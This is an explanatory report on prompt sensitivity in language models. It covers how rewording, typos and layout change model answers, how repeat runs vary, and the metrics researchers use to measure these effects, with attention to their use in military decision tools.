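# Prompt Sensitivity in Language Models: How Wording Changes Outputs, How to Measure It, and What It Means for Military Tools

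## What prompt sensitivity is

Prompt sensitivity is how much a large language model's output changes when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is the text someone gives it, including the instructions, the question and any examples. Two people who ask for the same thing in different words can get different replies, and one of the replies may be wrong.

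Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, asked LLaMA 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, which actor played Newman in the comedy Seinfeld and also appears in the series The Exes. When the question opened "What American actor and comedian known for playing the role of Newman in Seinfeld", the model correctly answered Wayne Knight. When it opened "What is the name of the American actor who played Newman in Seinfeld", the model answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". The wording that failed is, if anything, the clearer of the two. Newer models are also sensitive to small changes in a prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typing errors and stray spaces lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, by several points.

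### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelling of it may break into several. As *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes these lists through a stack of layers in which each position draws only on the text to its left. From the list at the last position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from the textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models*, the model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and after it has produced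 "Charles", the most probable next token is "Darwin".

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token. At one, it picks a token with a probability of 0.3 about three times in ten.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer when two options are nearly tied. Suppose option B on a multiple-choice question scores 0.1 higher than option A. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to *e* raised to the gap between their scores, so B leads A by roughly 52.5 to 47.5, leaving the other options aside. Now someone rewords the question. The new tokens slightly change the scores at the last layer, and B loses 0.2 relative to A. A now leads by 52.5 to 47.5, and at temperature zero the answer flips from B to A. If B had led by 3, the same shift would only have moved the split from about 95 to 5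 to about 94 to 6, and the answer would still be B.

In a longer reply, the first changed token can affect the rest of the text, because every later token depends on the ones before it. For example, a reply that starts with "Yes" usually goes on to justify that answer.

### Templates, worked examples and benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of those questions it gets right. To run a benchmark, researchers put each question into a prompt template, a wording and layout that stay the same for every question.

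Changing only the prompt's template can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. The model correctly chose dogs when the labels "Answers:" and "Answer:" appeared around the options, but chose chickens when the same labels were in capitals.

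Templates often also contain worked examples, a few solved questions placed before the real one to show the model what kind of answer to give. Predictions change with the choice and order of these examples, according to the survey of earlier work in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025).

A template that helps a model answer one question can hurt it on another. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, compared four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all questions. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the particular pairing of template and question.

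Accuracy can hide prompt sensitivity. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM Research program that applies one rewording at a time to a benchmark. One of its edits swaps easily confused words, such as "of" and "off". Accuracy barely changed on any model Tran tried, yet around fifty answers changed on each, because the edit broke some answers and accidentally fixed others. An item-level change is a difference between wordings in the answer to a single question, or in whether that answer is correct.

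### The changes that studies make

Tran's catalogue lists 68 changes in 11 families. Nearly all of them change the sequence of tokens but are easy for a person to overlook. The table groups the main kinds and shows where each can change the request itself as well as its wording.

| Kind of change | Example | Where the request itself may change |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "What best describes skin?" becomes "Whaft best describeSS skin?" | When the error happens to spell another real word |
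| Punctuation and layout | A doubled space, a line break in mid-sentence, a label in capitals | Seldom, though markup for computer code can present the text as code |
| Synonyms | "Quick" becomes "swift", "jumps" becomes "leaps" | When the new word is broader or narrower than the old one |
| Sentence order | Clauses or premises in a different sequence | When the order carried emphasis or told what happened first |
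| Order of options | The same four answers in another order | Not at all, provided the answer key moves with them |
| Role or tone | "I'm really eager to know" before the question, or an assigned persona | Often |

The skin question in the first row is one of twelve cases that Tran prints from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. With the typing errors, the model's top choice moved from "flexible" to "brittle". In another case, "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", it moved from wind to snow. Tran selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such flips occur. The software ranked the answer options by probability rather than having the models write out a reply.

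Typing and dictation introduce different kinds of noise into prompts, and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers both. Swapping two letters can break a word into fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data. An "um" or a "you know" transcribed by speech-to-text software adds familiar tokens and leaves the original words whole, so it mostly just makes the prompt longer.

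### Where a rewording ends

A rewording, strictly, leaves what is asked unchanged. Researchers apply that rule in different ways, and the differences matter for what their numbers mean.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless to meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They had a language model check samples of every change, and three human experts check the riskier ones, such as dropped or merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Razavi and colleagues instead require both prompts to express the same information need, but at least one of their printed pairs seems to break this rule. "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became a question about the "geographical location" where they meet. The model gave the vague answer "Sudan's confluence", which counted as an error because the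 dataset expects Khartoum, even though the reworded question no longer asked for a city.

Tran asked a language model more directly whether the two texts meant the same thing. The model judged that meaning was preserved in all changes of layout and padding and in 74% of word-level changes. Personas and expressions of urgency scored poorly, since the model tended to treat them as changing the message. The test used only six source texts, so the percentages are rough. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, count personas and emotional phrases among the changes that preserve meaning.

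Both positions are defensible, depending on the task. The answer to a factual question, such as the boiling point of water, should be the same whoever asks, but a model could reasonably give a medic and a supply officer different advice about the same convoy. Tests of a tool that gives advice therefore need to measure sensitivity to role and tone separately from sensitivity to spelling and layout.

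Changing what a prompt emphasizes can also change the output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two prompts for a ranked list of twenty genes from the same table, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. For some models, the two lists barely overlapped. The paper acknowledges that the prompts may have set slightly different priorities, and a scientist given those two instructions might also have produced two different lists.

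Some reported sensitivity comes from prompts that barely state the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, gave the base version of LLaMA 3.1 ten bare prompts and ten fuller prompts that named the task and the permitted answers. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the bare prompts averaged 43.6% accuracy with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 14.4 points. The fuller prompts averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With the bare prompts, the model often assigned the permitted answers such low probabilities that choosing the most probable one was nearly random. On a benchmark of news articles, however, the fuller prompts lowered accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to how researchers score the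 answers.

### Changed facts and deliberate attacks

A test of prompt sensitivity must change only the wording of a prompt and keep the facts the same. If a report first mentions three vehicles and then thirty, the assessment should change. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a paper on medical models, likewise considers only cases in which the output should have stayed the same but changed. A model can also fail by not changing its output when the facts change, which is easy to overlook. A program that answered "hold position" to every prompt would have no prompt sensitivity, but it would be useless.

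Deliberate attacks are a separate matter because attackers search for the most harmful wording, whereas prompt sensitivity concerns the wordings that ordinary users produce without trying. Tran's catalogue excludes eight changes from robustness tests because they add hidden instructions, for instance in invisible characters, or otherwise alter the task. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since the catalogue allows swapping a Latin "a" for the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, a trick that forgers also use, because the text reads the same and carries no added instruction.

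### Repeat variation

The same prompt can also give different outputs when it is run twice. This is called repeat variation. It happens by design at any temperature above zero, because the program then draws tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero should, in principle, eliminate it.

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, just after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

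The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When the laboratory substituted software that keeps the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. The fix slowed the computation, and in a trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

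Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. The figure of 80 is the number of different texts, which doesn't show how many of them differed in substance. For a tool that recommends actions, the relevant measure is the number of different decisions.

If a researcher runs each wording once and the outputs differ, the difference could come from the wording or from the variation between repeats of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) separates the two causes, using models that watch a robot and score its progress. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 across ten repeats of the same prompt and 0.52 across paraphrases, which is nearly six times as large.

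That ratio does not carry over to every task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the outputs were, and repeat runs explained about 11%. For fluency, prompts explained 4% and repeat runs 34%. The prompts differed in more than wording, so these shares do not measure prompt sensitivity, but they show that repeat runs can account for more of the variance than the choice of prompt. Steady output on repeat runs is also weak evidence that wording has little effect. In *When Stability Fails*, the gene lists differed between prompts even where each prompt produced nearly the same list every time.

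### When many people ask the same question

Soldiers and analysts who share a tool will word the same question differently, some in full sentences and some in shorthand. If the tool is sensitive to wording, the recommendation each of them gets depends partly on phrasing that none of them would think relevant. Each person sees only one reply, so they may not notice that the recommendations differ.

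Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on an Oxford study that offers a partial parallel in medicine. In the study, published in February 2026, almost 1,300 volunteers discussed prepared medical scenarios with chatbots running on GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3, all models from 2024. Accuracy was higher when the researchers entered the scenarios themselves. When the volunteers described them in conversation, it dropped below 35% for naming the condition and to about 44% for choosing the right course of action. Wording probably explains only part of that drop, since people in conversation also decide which facts to mention.

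## How prompt sensitivity is turned into a number

To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester asks a model the same questions in several wordings and grades the answers. The results form a grid, with a row for each question and a column for each wording. Most measures summarize that grid, and the same model can be sensitive to wording by one measure but not by another.

The grid below uses invented data for a model that answers four questions, each asked in three wordings. A 1 is a correct answer and a 0 is an incorrect one. The last column counts how many of the three pairs of wordings (A with B, A with C, B with C) gave different results.

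| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Q2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Q3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Whole test | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 of 12 |

The results on Q2 and Q3 depend on the wording, but the bottom row doesn't show this because every wording scores 50%. When wording A is replaced with wording B, the model gets Q2 wrong instead of right and Q3 right instead of wrong, so its overall score stays the same.

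### Accuracy under each wording

Performance spread is accuracy under the best wording minus accuracy under the worst. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined it for changes of format such as separators, spacing and capitals:

spread = max A(p) − min A(p)

Here A(p) is the model's accuracy with prompt template p, and the maximum and minimum are over all the templates tested. In the grid, the spread is 50 − 50 = 0. The measure requires an answer key and uses only the best and worst templates' accuracies.

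A spread also depends on how many templates the tester tried. A sample of ten can easily miss the best and worst templates, so Sclar and colleagues treat a spread from ten formats as a lower bound. To search more widely, they wrote a program that uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of questions, then runs more batches on those that look most extreme so far. This let them search 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for under $10 a task on average.

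Chance can inflate the measured spread. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under each of ten wordings, and the tester scores each wording on its own random sample of 100 questions. Luck alone would typically put the best wording about 15 points above the worst. Using the same questions for every wording removes much of this noise.

The standard deviation across wordings uses every column of the grid:

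SD = √( (1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² )

Aᵢ is accuracy under wording i, Ā is the mean accuracy and n is the number of wordings. Suppose one model scores 70% under nine wordings and 50% under a tenth, while another scores 70% under five and 50% under the other five. Both have a spread of 20 points, but the standard deviation is 6 points for the first and 10 for the second. In the grid, both the spread and the standard deviation are zero.

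The range and standard deviation can also be checked against each other, because the standard deviation can never be smaller than the range divided by √(2n), where n is the number of templates. *Flaw or Artifact?* reports a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005 for the model Gemma-2 on a science benchmark with 12 templates, using a model judge (a language model that marks another model's answers). A range of 0.17 would require a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, so one of the figures is wrong. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with the reported standard deviation.

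### Mean, best and worst accuracy

Someone choosing a model usually wants to know how well it will do, as well as how much its accuracy varies. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right summary depends on who is asking, and they propose these:

best = max A(p)

average = (1/n) × Σ A(p)

saturation = 1 − (best − average)

combined score = saturation × best

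The best accuracy suits developers who will put every input into one fixed template, because they can choose the one that works best. Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the choice on new questions, because a template may have come out ahead on one sample by chance. The average is for companies that build language models and want to report how a new one performs across phrasings. The combined score is meant for products such as general chatbots, where users write the prompts and the model has to be both capable and consistent across phrasings.

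On a rhyming task, the 2023 model Falcon-Instruct-7B had a best accuracy of 0.74, which tied for first place, but an average of 0.17. Its saturation was therefore 0.43 and its combined score 0.32. A model with a best accuracy of 0.50 and an average of 0.48 would have a combined score of 0.49. In the grid, the best and average are both 0.50, so saturation is 1 and the combined score is 0.50.

Mizrahi and colleagues also compute divergence, which is a model's accuracy with a benchmark's original template minus its average accuracy across wordings, divided by the standard deviation across those wordings. It measures how unusually high or low the model scored with the published wording.

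None of their summaries uses the worst accuracy, min A(p), which matters most when users write their own prompts and nobody can stop them from using a bad wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier work in which even strong open models did much worse under their worst prompts, which were often hard to predict. But the worst accuracy depends on a single wording, so one badly written paraphrase that changes the question can lower it. A tester should therefore read the prompt with the lowest accuracy before attributing the result to the model.

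### Whether models keep their rank

A buyer comparing several models may care less about exact accuracies than about whether the same model wins under every wording. Spearman's rank correlation compares the rankings that two wordings produce:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dₖ² / (K × (K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and dₖ is the difference between model k's rank under one wording and its rank under the other. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are four models and the top two swap places, ρ is 0.8. *Flaw or Artifact?* averages ρ over all pairs of templates.

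Mizrahi and colleagues use two statistics named after Maurice Kendall. Kendall's τ counts pairs of models:

τ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U) )

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order under both wordings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. T and U are the numbers of ties in each ranking. For the swap above, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

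Kendall's W covers all m wordings at once:

W = 12 × Σ (Rₖ − R̄)² / (m² × (K³ − K))

Rₖ is the sum of model k's ranks over all the wordings, and R̄ is the mean of those sums. W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings agree less. When there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so with m = 100 wordings it is almost equal to W.

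Rank measures require an answer key and several models. They don't detect a loss that all the models share. If a rewording lowered every model's score by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1. Rank measures can also exaggerate small differences, since two models half a point apart may swap places by chance. With only four models, one such swap would lower ρ noticeably.

### Changes on single questions

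The measures so far all start from the bottom row of the grid. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, start from the individual rows instead, with a measure they call PromptSensiScore. For each question, it averages the difference in score over all pairs of wordings:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

Y(p) is 1 for a correct answer under wording p and 0 for an incorrect one. PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. In the grid, S is 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, so the score is 1/3. This is the chance that, for a question and two different wordings picked at random, exactly one wording gets a correct answer.

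For open-ended tasks, Y can be a quality score between 0 and 1 assigned by a model judge. The measure then needs no answer key, but any instability in the judge affects the result.

Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if it scores below 0.1, though they add that requirements vary by task. With right-or-wrong marking and their 12 prompts, the maximum score is 0.55, because even a question that splits six to six has only 36 differing pairs out of 66. A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret because it could mean that one wording gives a different result from the other 11 on 60% of questions, or that the wordings split evenly on 18% of questions. On the affected questions, rewording the prompt would be much more likely to change whether the answer is right in the second case.

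In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measure the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording and the share it gets right under all of them. In the grid these shares are 75% and 25%, and they call the 50-point difference the reliability gap. The best and worst accuracies were both 50%, because each is calculated using one wording for the whole test. Faghih and colleagues in effect choose the best or worst wording separately for each question, which is closer to what happens when every user phrases things differently.

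Adding wordings can only lower the share of questions a model gets right under all of them and raise the share it gets right under at least one. Faghih and colleagues use the second share to estimate what the model knows, but guessing would inflate it badly on multiple-choice tests. A program that guessed at random among four options would get 94% of questions right at least once in ten tries. Their own tests use written answers, where lucky guesses are rarer.

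They also report the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across all wordings. This rate depends on which wording counts as the original. In the grid, it is zero if the original is wording A, which always matches the majority, and 50% if it is wording B. A related figure, the flip rate, is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording that have a wrong majority answer. With B as the original, it is also 50%.

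The simplest count is the share of questions with at least two different results, which is 50% in the grid. Qin and colleagues report the reverse, output consistency, which is the share of questions that get the same answer under every template. Real models show the pattern in the grid. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing typically changed accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but up to 47% of their paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

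Marking answers only as right or wrong hides changes from one wrong answer to another. If Q4 asks for a city and the model names a different wrong city under each wording, the row is still 0, 0, 0. Faghih and colleagues partly avoid this problem in mathematics by comparing the numerical answers.

### Measures that need no answer key

A military staff asking for a course of action usually has no answer key. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a measure for tasks in which a model assigns one label from a fixed list. They call it simply sensitivity:

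sensitivity = − Σ p(c) × ln p(c) / ln C

C is the number of possible labels, and p(c) is the share of wordings under which the model picks label c. The sum is the entropy of the labels, a standard measure of how spread out they are. Dividing by ln C makes the result run from 0, when every wording gets the same label, to 1, when the model picks each label equally often.

A tool might sort incoming reports into routine, urgent and critical. If a tester words one report in 30 ways, and 27 wordings get "routine" and 3 get "urgent", sensitivity is 0.30. If the wordings split 15 to 15, it is 0.63. The formula treats all labels as equally far apart, so 27 "routine" and 3 "critical" would also give 0.30, although confusing routine with critical could matter far more. Scores also aren't comparable between tasks with different numbers of labels, because an even split between two labels gives 1.0 when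 only two are available and 0.26 when there are fourteen.

The measure needs no answer key, so a developer can use it to find which inputs to examine before anyone has labeled the correct answers. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 classify questions by the type of answer they call for, then listed the ten most sensitive questions. All ten asked for dates. When they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that dates belong in the "number" class, sensitivity fell on all ten.

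Their second measure, consistency, does need the true labels. It compares two items that belong to the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Here p(c) is the share of wordings that give the first item label c, and q(c) is the same share for the second item. If one critical report is labeled "critical" under every wording, and another is labeled "critical" under half the wordings and "urgent" under the other half, their consistency is 0.5. The published figure is the average consistency over all pairs of items in a class.

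Errica and colleagues interpret the two measures together. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording causes similar mistakes throughout the class, and a better prompt may fix them. If sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the same rewordings cause different mistakes on similar items, and the model may be unsuited to the task. Both measures work only for classification, and their values depend on which rewordings are used. Errica and colleagues had language models write the rewordings and acknowledge that such a sample may be biased.

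Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure changes in the model's probabilities. They argue that a model which gives the same wrong answer every time is less sensitive than one which gives a new wrong answer for each wording, and that accuracy can't tell them apart. They also want to detect a change in the model's confidence when the answer stays the same. For a single request worded in N ways, their index is

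ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |ln P(yⱼ given xᵢ) − ln P(yⱼ given xⱼ)|

xᵢ and xⱼ are two wordings, yⱼ is the model's response to xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens. P(yⱼ given xᵢ) is the probability that the model would have produced the same response if it had received the other wording. If wording made no difference, the two probabilities would be equal and ψ would be zero. POSIX is the average of ψ over all requests in a dataset.

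A large ψ does not necessarily mean that the answer changed. In the near-tie described earlier, where option B fell from 52.5% to 47.5% and lost to A, ψ is 0.10. If B instead drops from 90% to 60% and remains the answer, ψ is 0.41, about four times as large. A researcher studying the model may be interested in the larger shift in probability, but a commander who acts on the answer would be more concerned about the changed answer.

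Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that two responses can mean the same thing in different words and still have very different probabilities. Dividing by Lⱼ makes long and short responses comparable, but it can also hide a change. If one token in a 200-token reply turns "hold" into "advance", the method divides that token's effect by 200. POSIX also requires the probability of a given response under a prompt that did not produce it, which many commercial services don't provide. The experiments used eight open models. With ten wordings, the method scores ten responses under ten prompts each, which takes 100 calculations per request.

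Qin and colleagues measure prompt sensitivity with an index that compares how groups of input words jointly affect the output before and after the template changes. Across 50 open models, the index tended to be higher where outputs were less consistent.

### Subtracting repeat variation

All the measures above can count variation between repeated runs of the same prompt as an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of language models used as judges, corrects for this. It gives each item to the same judge four times, twice in wording A and twice in wording B.

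Paraphrase agreement is the share of cases in which two wordings of one request get the same decision. Repeat agreement is the share in which the identical prompt, run twice, gets the same decision. The measure is the difference:

effect of wording = paraphrase agreement − repeat agreement

A negative number means that rewording the prompt changes more decisions than rerunning it does. When a Claude Haiku model rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, its paraphrase agreement was 0.792 and its repeat agreement was 0.998, so the effect was −0.206. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a lower paraphrase agreement, 0.616, but its repeat agreement was only 0.670, so the effect was −0.054 and most of its instability did not come from wording.

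Heavy repeat variation shrinks the measured effect of wording, so the DeepSeek model's result doesn't show that wording barely affects it. Suppose that rewording reverses a judge's usual yes-or-no verdict on 20% of items. If the judge always gives its usual verdict for each wording, repeat agreement is 1.00, paraphrase agreement is 0.80, and the measured effect is −0.20. If random variation makes it give the opposite verdict one time in ten, repeat agreement falls to 0.82 and paraphrase agreement to about 0.69. The measured effect shrinks to about −0.13, although rewording still reverses the usual verdict on 20% of items.

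For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results with a repeat agreement below 0.90. In an early trial, a wrong setting had lowered the agreement to 0.864, and the entire effect of wording disappeared. A drawback of the cutoff is that it removes results based on a number that goes into the measure, so they report averages with and without it. For the coherence ratings, the average effect was −0.181 with the cutoff and −0.158 without.

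Agreement can also be high simply because a model nearly always gives the same answer. Two sets of verdicts that each contain 95% "yes", with no other connection between them, would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, κ is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues report it alongside the raw agreement.

The measured sensitivity also depends on which wordings the tester compares. In the grid at the start, wordings A and C agree on every question, while A and B agree on only half. A tester who compared only A and C would find no prompt sensitivity.

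*ReJump* (2025), a paper on how models reason, uses division where Bellibatlu and colleagues use subtraction. It divides the standard deviation across three wordings by the standard deviation across three runs of one wording. A result near 1 means that rewording causes about as much variation as rerunning. A ratio suits numerical scores, which have no natural rule for when two results count as the "same decision", but it becomes very large when reruns barely vary. Three values are also very few for estimating a standard deviation.

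### Comparing free text

Written recommendations have no labels to compare, and two of them can mean the same thing while sharing few words. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) uses BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. A smaller language model turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then calculates the cosine similarity between every list from one text and every list from the other. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

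*Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which used BERTScore to grade reports on wildfire smoke, writes out the remaining steps:

precision = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

recall = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

sᵢⱼ is the similarity between token i of the first text, which has m tokens, and token j of the second, which has n. Each token gets matched with its closest counterpart in the other text. Precision averages these matches over the first text and recall over the second. Swapping the texts swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same, which makes F1 the natural choice for comparing two outputs when neither is the correct one.

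Shrivastava and colleagues rescale F1 to run from roughly 0 to 1, subtract it from 1, and average the result over all pairs of responses, so twenty responses give 190 pairs. Identical texts score 0, and a score of 1 usually means that the texts are unrelated, as with "i like apples" and "she dislikes driving". They take a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning, based on checks with deliberately altered texts.

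The measure needs no answer key and no token probabilities from the model under test. It can compare responses to different wordings or repeated responses to one prompt, so a tester can measure both kinds of variation on the same scale. The scores depend on which model supplies the lists of numbers. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, concludes that no single configuration clearly outperforms the rest. Testers who publish a score should therefore name the model used to compute it, and they shouldn't compare scores based on different models.

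Averaging over tokens creates the same problem as in POSIX. Two long plans that match except for one sentence, say on whether to open fire, would get a low inconsistency score. Shrivastava and colleagues found that an added sentence of irrelevant text counted for less as the text got longer, and the same would presumably be true of a sentence that reversed the plan. For military recommendations, someone also needs to extract the decision from each text and compare the decisions.

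### Stable and wrong

A model can be stable across wordings and still be wrong every time. If the model in the grid had failed all four questions under every wording, its spread, standard deviation and PromptSensiScore would all be zero, the best possible value. Bellibatlu and colleagues state that a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect paraphrase agreement of 1.0. Errica and colleagues note that a program that always picks the same label has a sensitivity of about 0 and a consistency of about 1. Both teams therefore treat accuracy as a separate result.

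When answers are marked only as right or wrong, low accuracy guarantees a low (good) PromptSensiScore, because answers can't switch between right and wrong unless some of them are right. With 12 wordings and an average accuracy of 5%, the score can't exceed about 0.10, so a model that is nearly always wrong comes close to the threshold for "highly robust" even if it isn't robust. The limit is the same at 95% accuracy, so readers need the accuracy to know whether a score of 0.1 came from a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

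Stable errors are also harder for users to notice. If two analysts ask the same question in different words and get conflicting answers, they have a reason to check. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research that uses this kind of inconsistency to detect claims a model has made up. If the model is consistently wrong, the analysts' answers will agree, which could make them more confident in the error.

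Combining accuracy and sensitivity into one number loses information that a buyer needs. Under the combined score of Mizrahi and colleagues, a model with 60% accuracy under every wording scores 0.60, and so does a model with 90% accuracy under its best wording and an average of about 57%. The second model is better for an application with one fixed template, and the first is probably safer where soldiers type their own questions.

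A clearer way to report both is to give the percentages of questions that a model gets right under every wording, under only some, and under none. For the grid, these are 25%, 50% and 25%. The table below matches each measure to a purpose. For every measure, the result should appear beside the model's accuracy, or beside an expert's assessment if there is no answer key.

| Purpose | Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
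|---|---|---|---|
| Show how far a benchmark score depends on the template | Performance spread and standard deviation | Answer key | Changes that cancel out across questions |
| Pick one fixed template for an application | Best accuracy, confirmed on new questions | Answer key | What happens when users write their own prompts |
| Judge a model that people will prompt freely | Average and worst accuracy | Answer key | Which questions change |
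| Choose between models | Average rank correlation or Kendall's W | Answer key and several models | Losses that all the models share |
| Estimate how often users will get conflicting results | PromptSensiScore and the share right under every wording | Answer key, or a model judge for PromptSensiScore | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
| Find unstable requests before anyone marks the answers | Errica and colleagues' sensitivity | A fixed list of labels | How serious a change of label is |
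| Decide whether to fix the prompt or replace the model | Errica and colleagues' consistency, read with sensitivity | True labels | Any task other than classification |
| Study shifts in a model's confidence | POSIX | Token probabilities | Whether the decision changed |
| Separate wording from repeat variation | Paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement | Repeat runs and a fixed set of decisions | Much of the effect when repeat agreement is low |
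| Compare written recommendations | One minus BERTScore | A named model to compare the texts | A short change that reverses a long text |

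## Benchmark experiments that reword the prompt

Some benchmark experiments change only the layout around each question. Others paraphrase the instruction or the question itself, or add typing errors. The experiments published before 2025 used models that are now obsolete, so their numbers are only of historical interest, but later researchers have reused many of their methods.

### Layout

Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts but kept the words, and therefore the request, the same. They wrote a grammar that builds prompt templates from fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering among commonly used styles.

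The experiment tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median performance spread was 7.5 points. Other papers usually quote the largest spread, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides which of four kinds of stereotype it involves (gender, profession, race or religion). With the field names "passage:" and "answer:" in the prompt, accuracy was 4.3%. Without the two colons, it was 82.6%. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the colons must have steered the model toward wrong categories.

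Going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. To cover many more, Sclar and colleagues used the search program described earlier, which they call FormatSpread. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs, and FormatSpread had a budget of 40,000. It chooses what to test as follows:

1. For each format, the program counts the right and wrong answers so far. These counts give a range of plausible accuracies, which is wide for a format with few results and narrow for one with many.
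2. In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's range and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the counts.
4. When it moves on to the worst format, it picks the lowest draw instead and reuses the results it already has.

The method, known as Thompson sampling, still occasionally tries a format with few results because the range of its plausible scores is wide. In a check on 31 tasks with a budget of 51,200 runs, it estimated the spread to within 1 point of the true value, compared with within 4 points when the runs were divided evenly among the formats.

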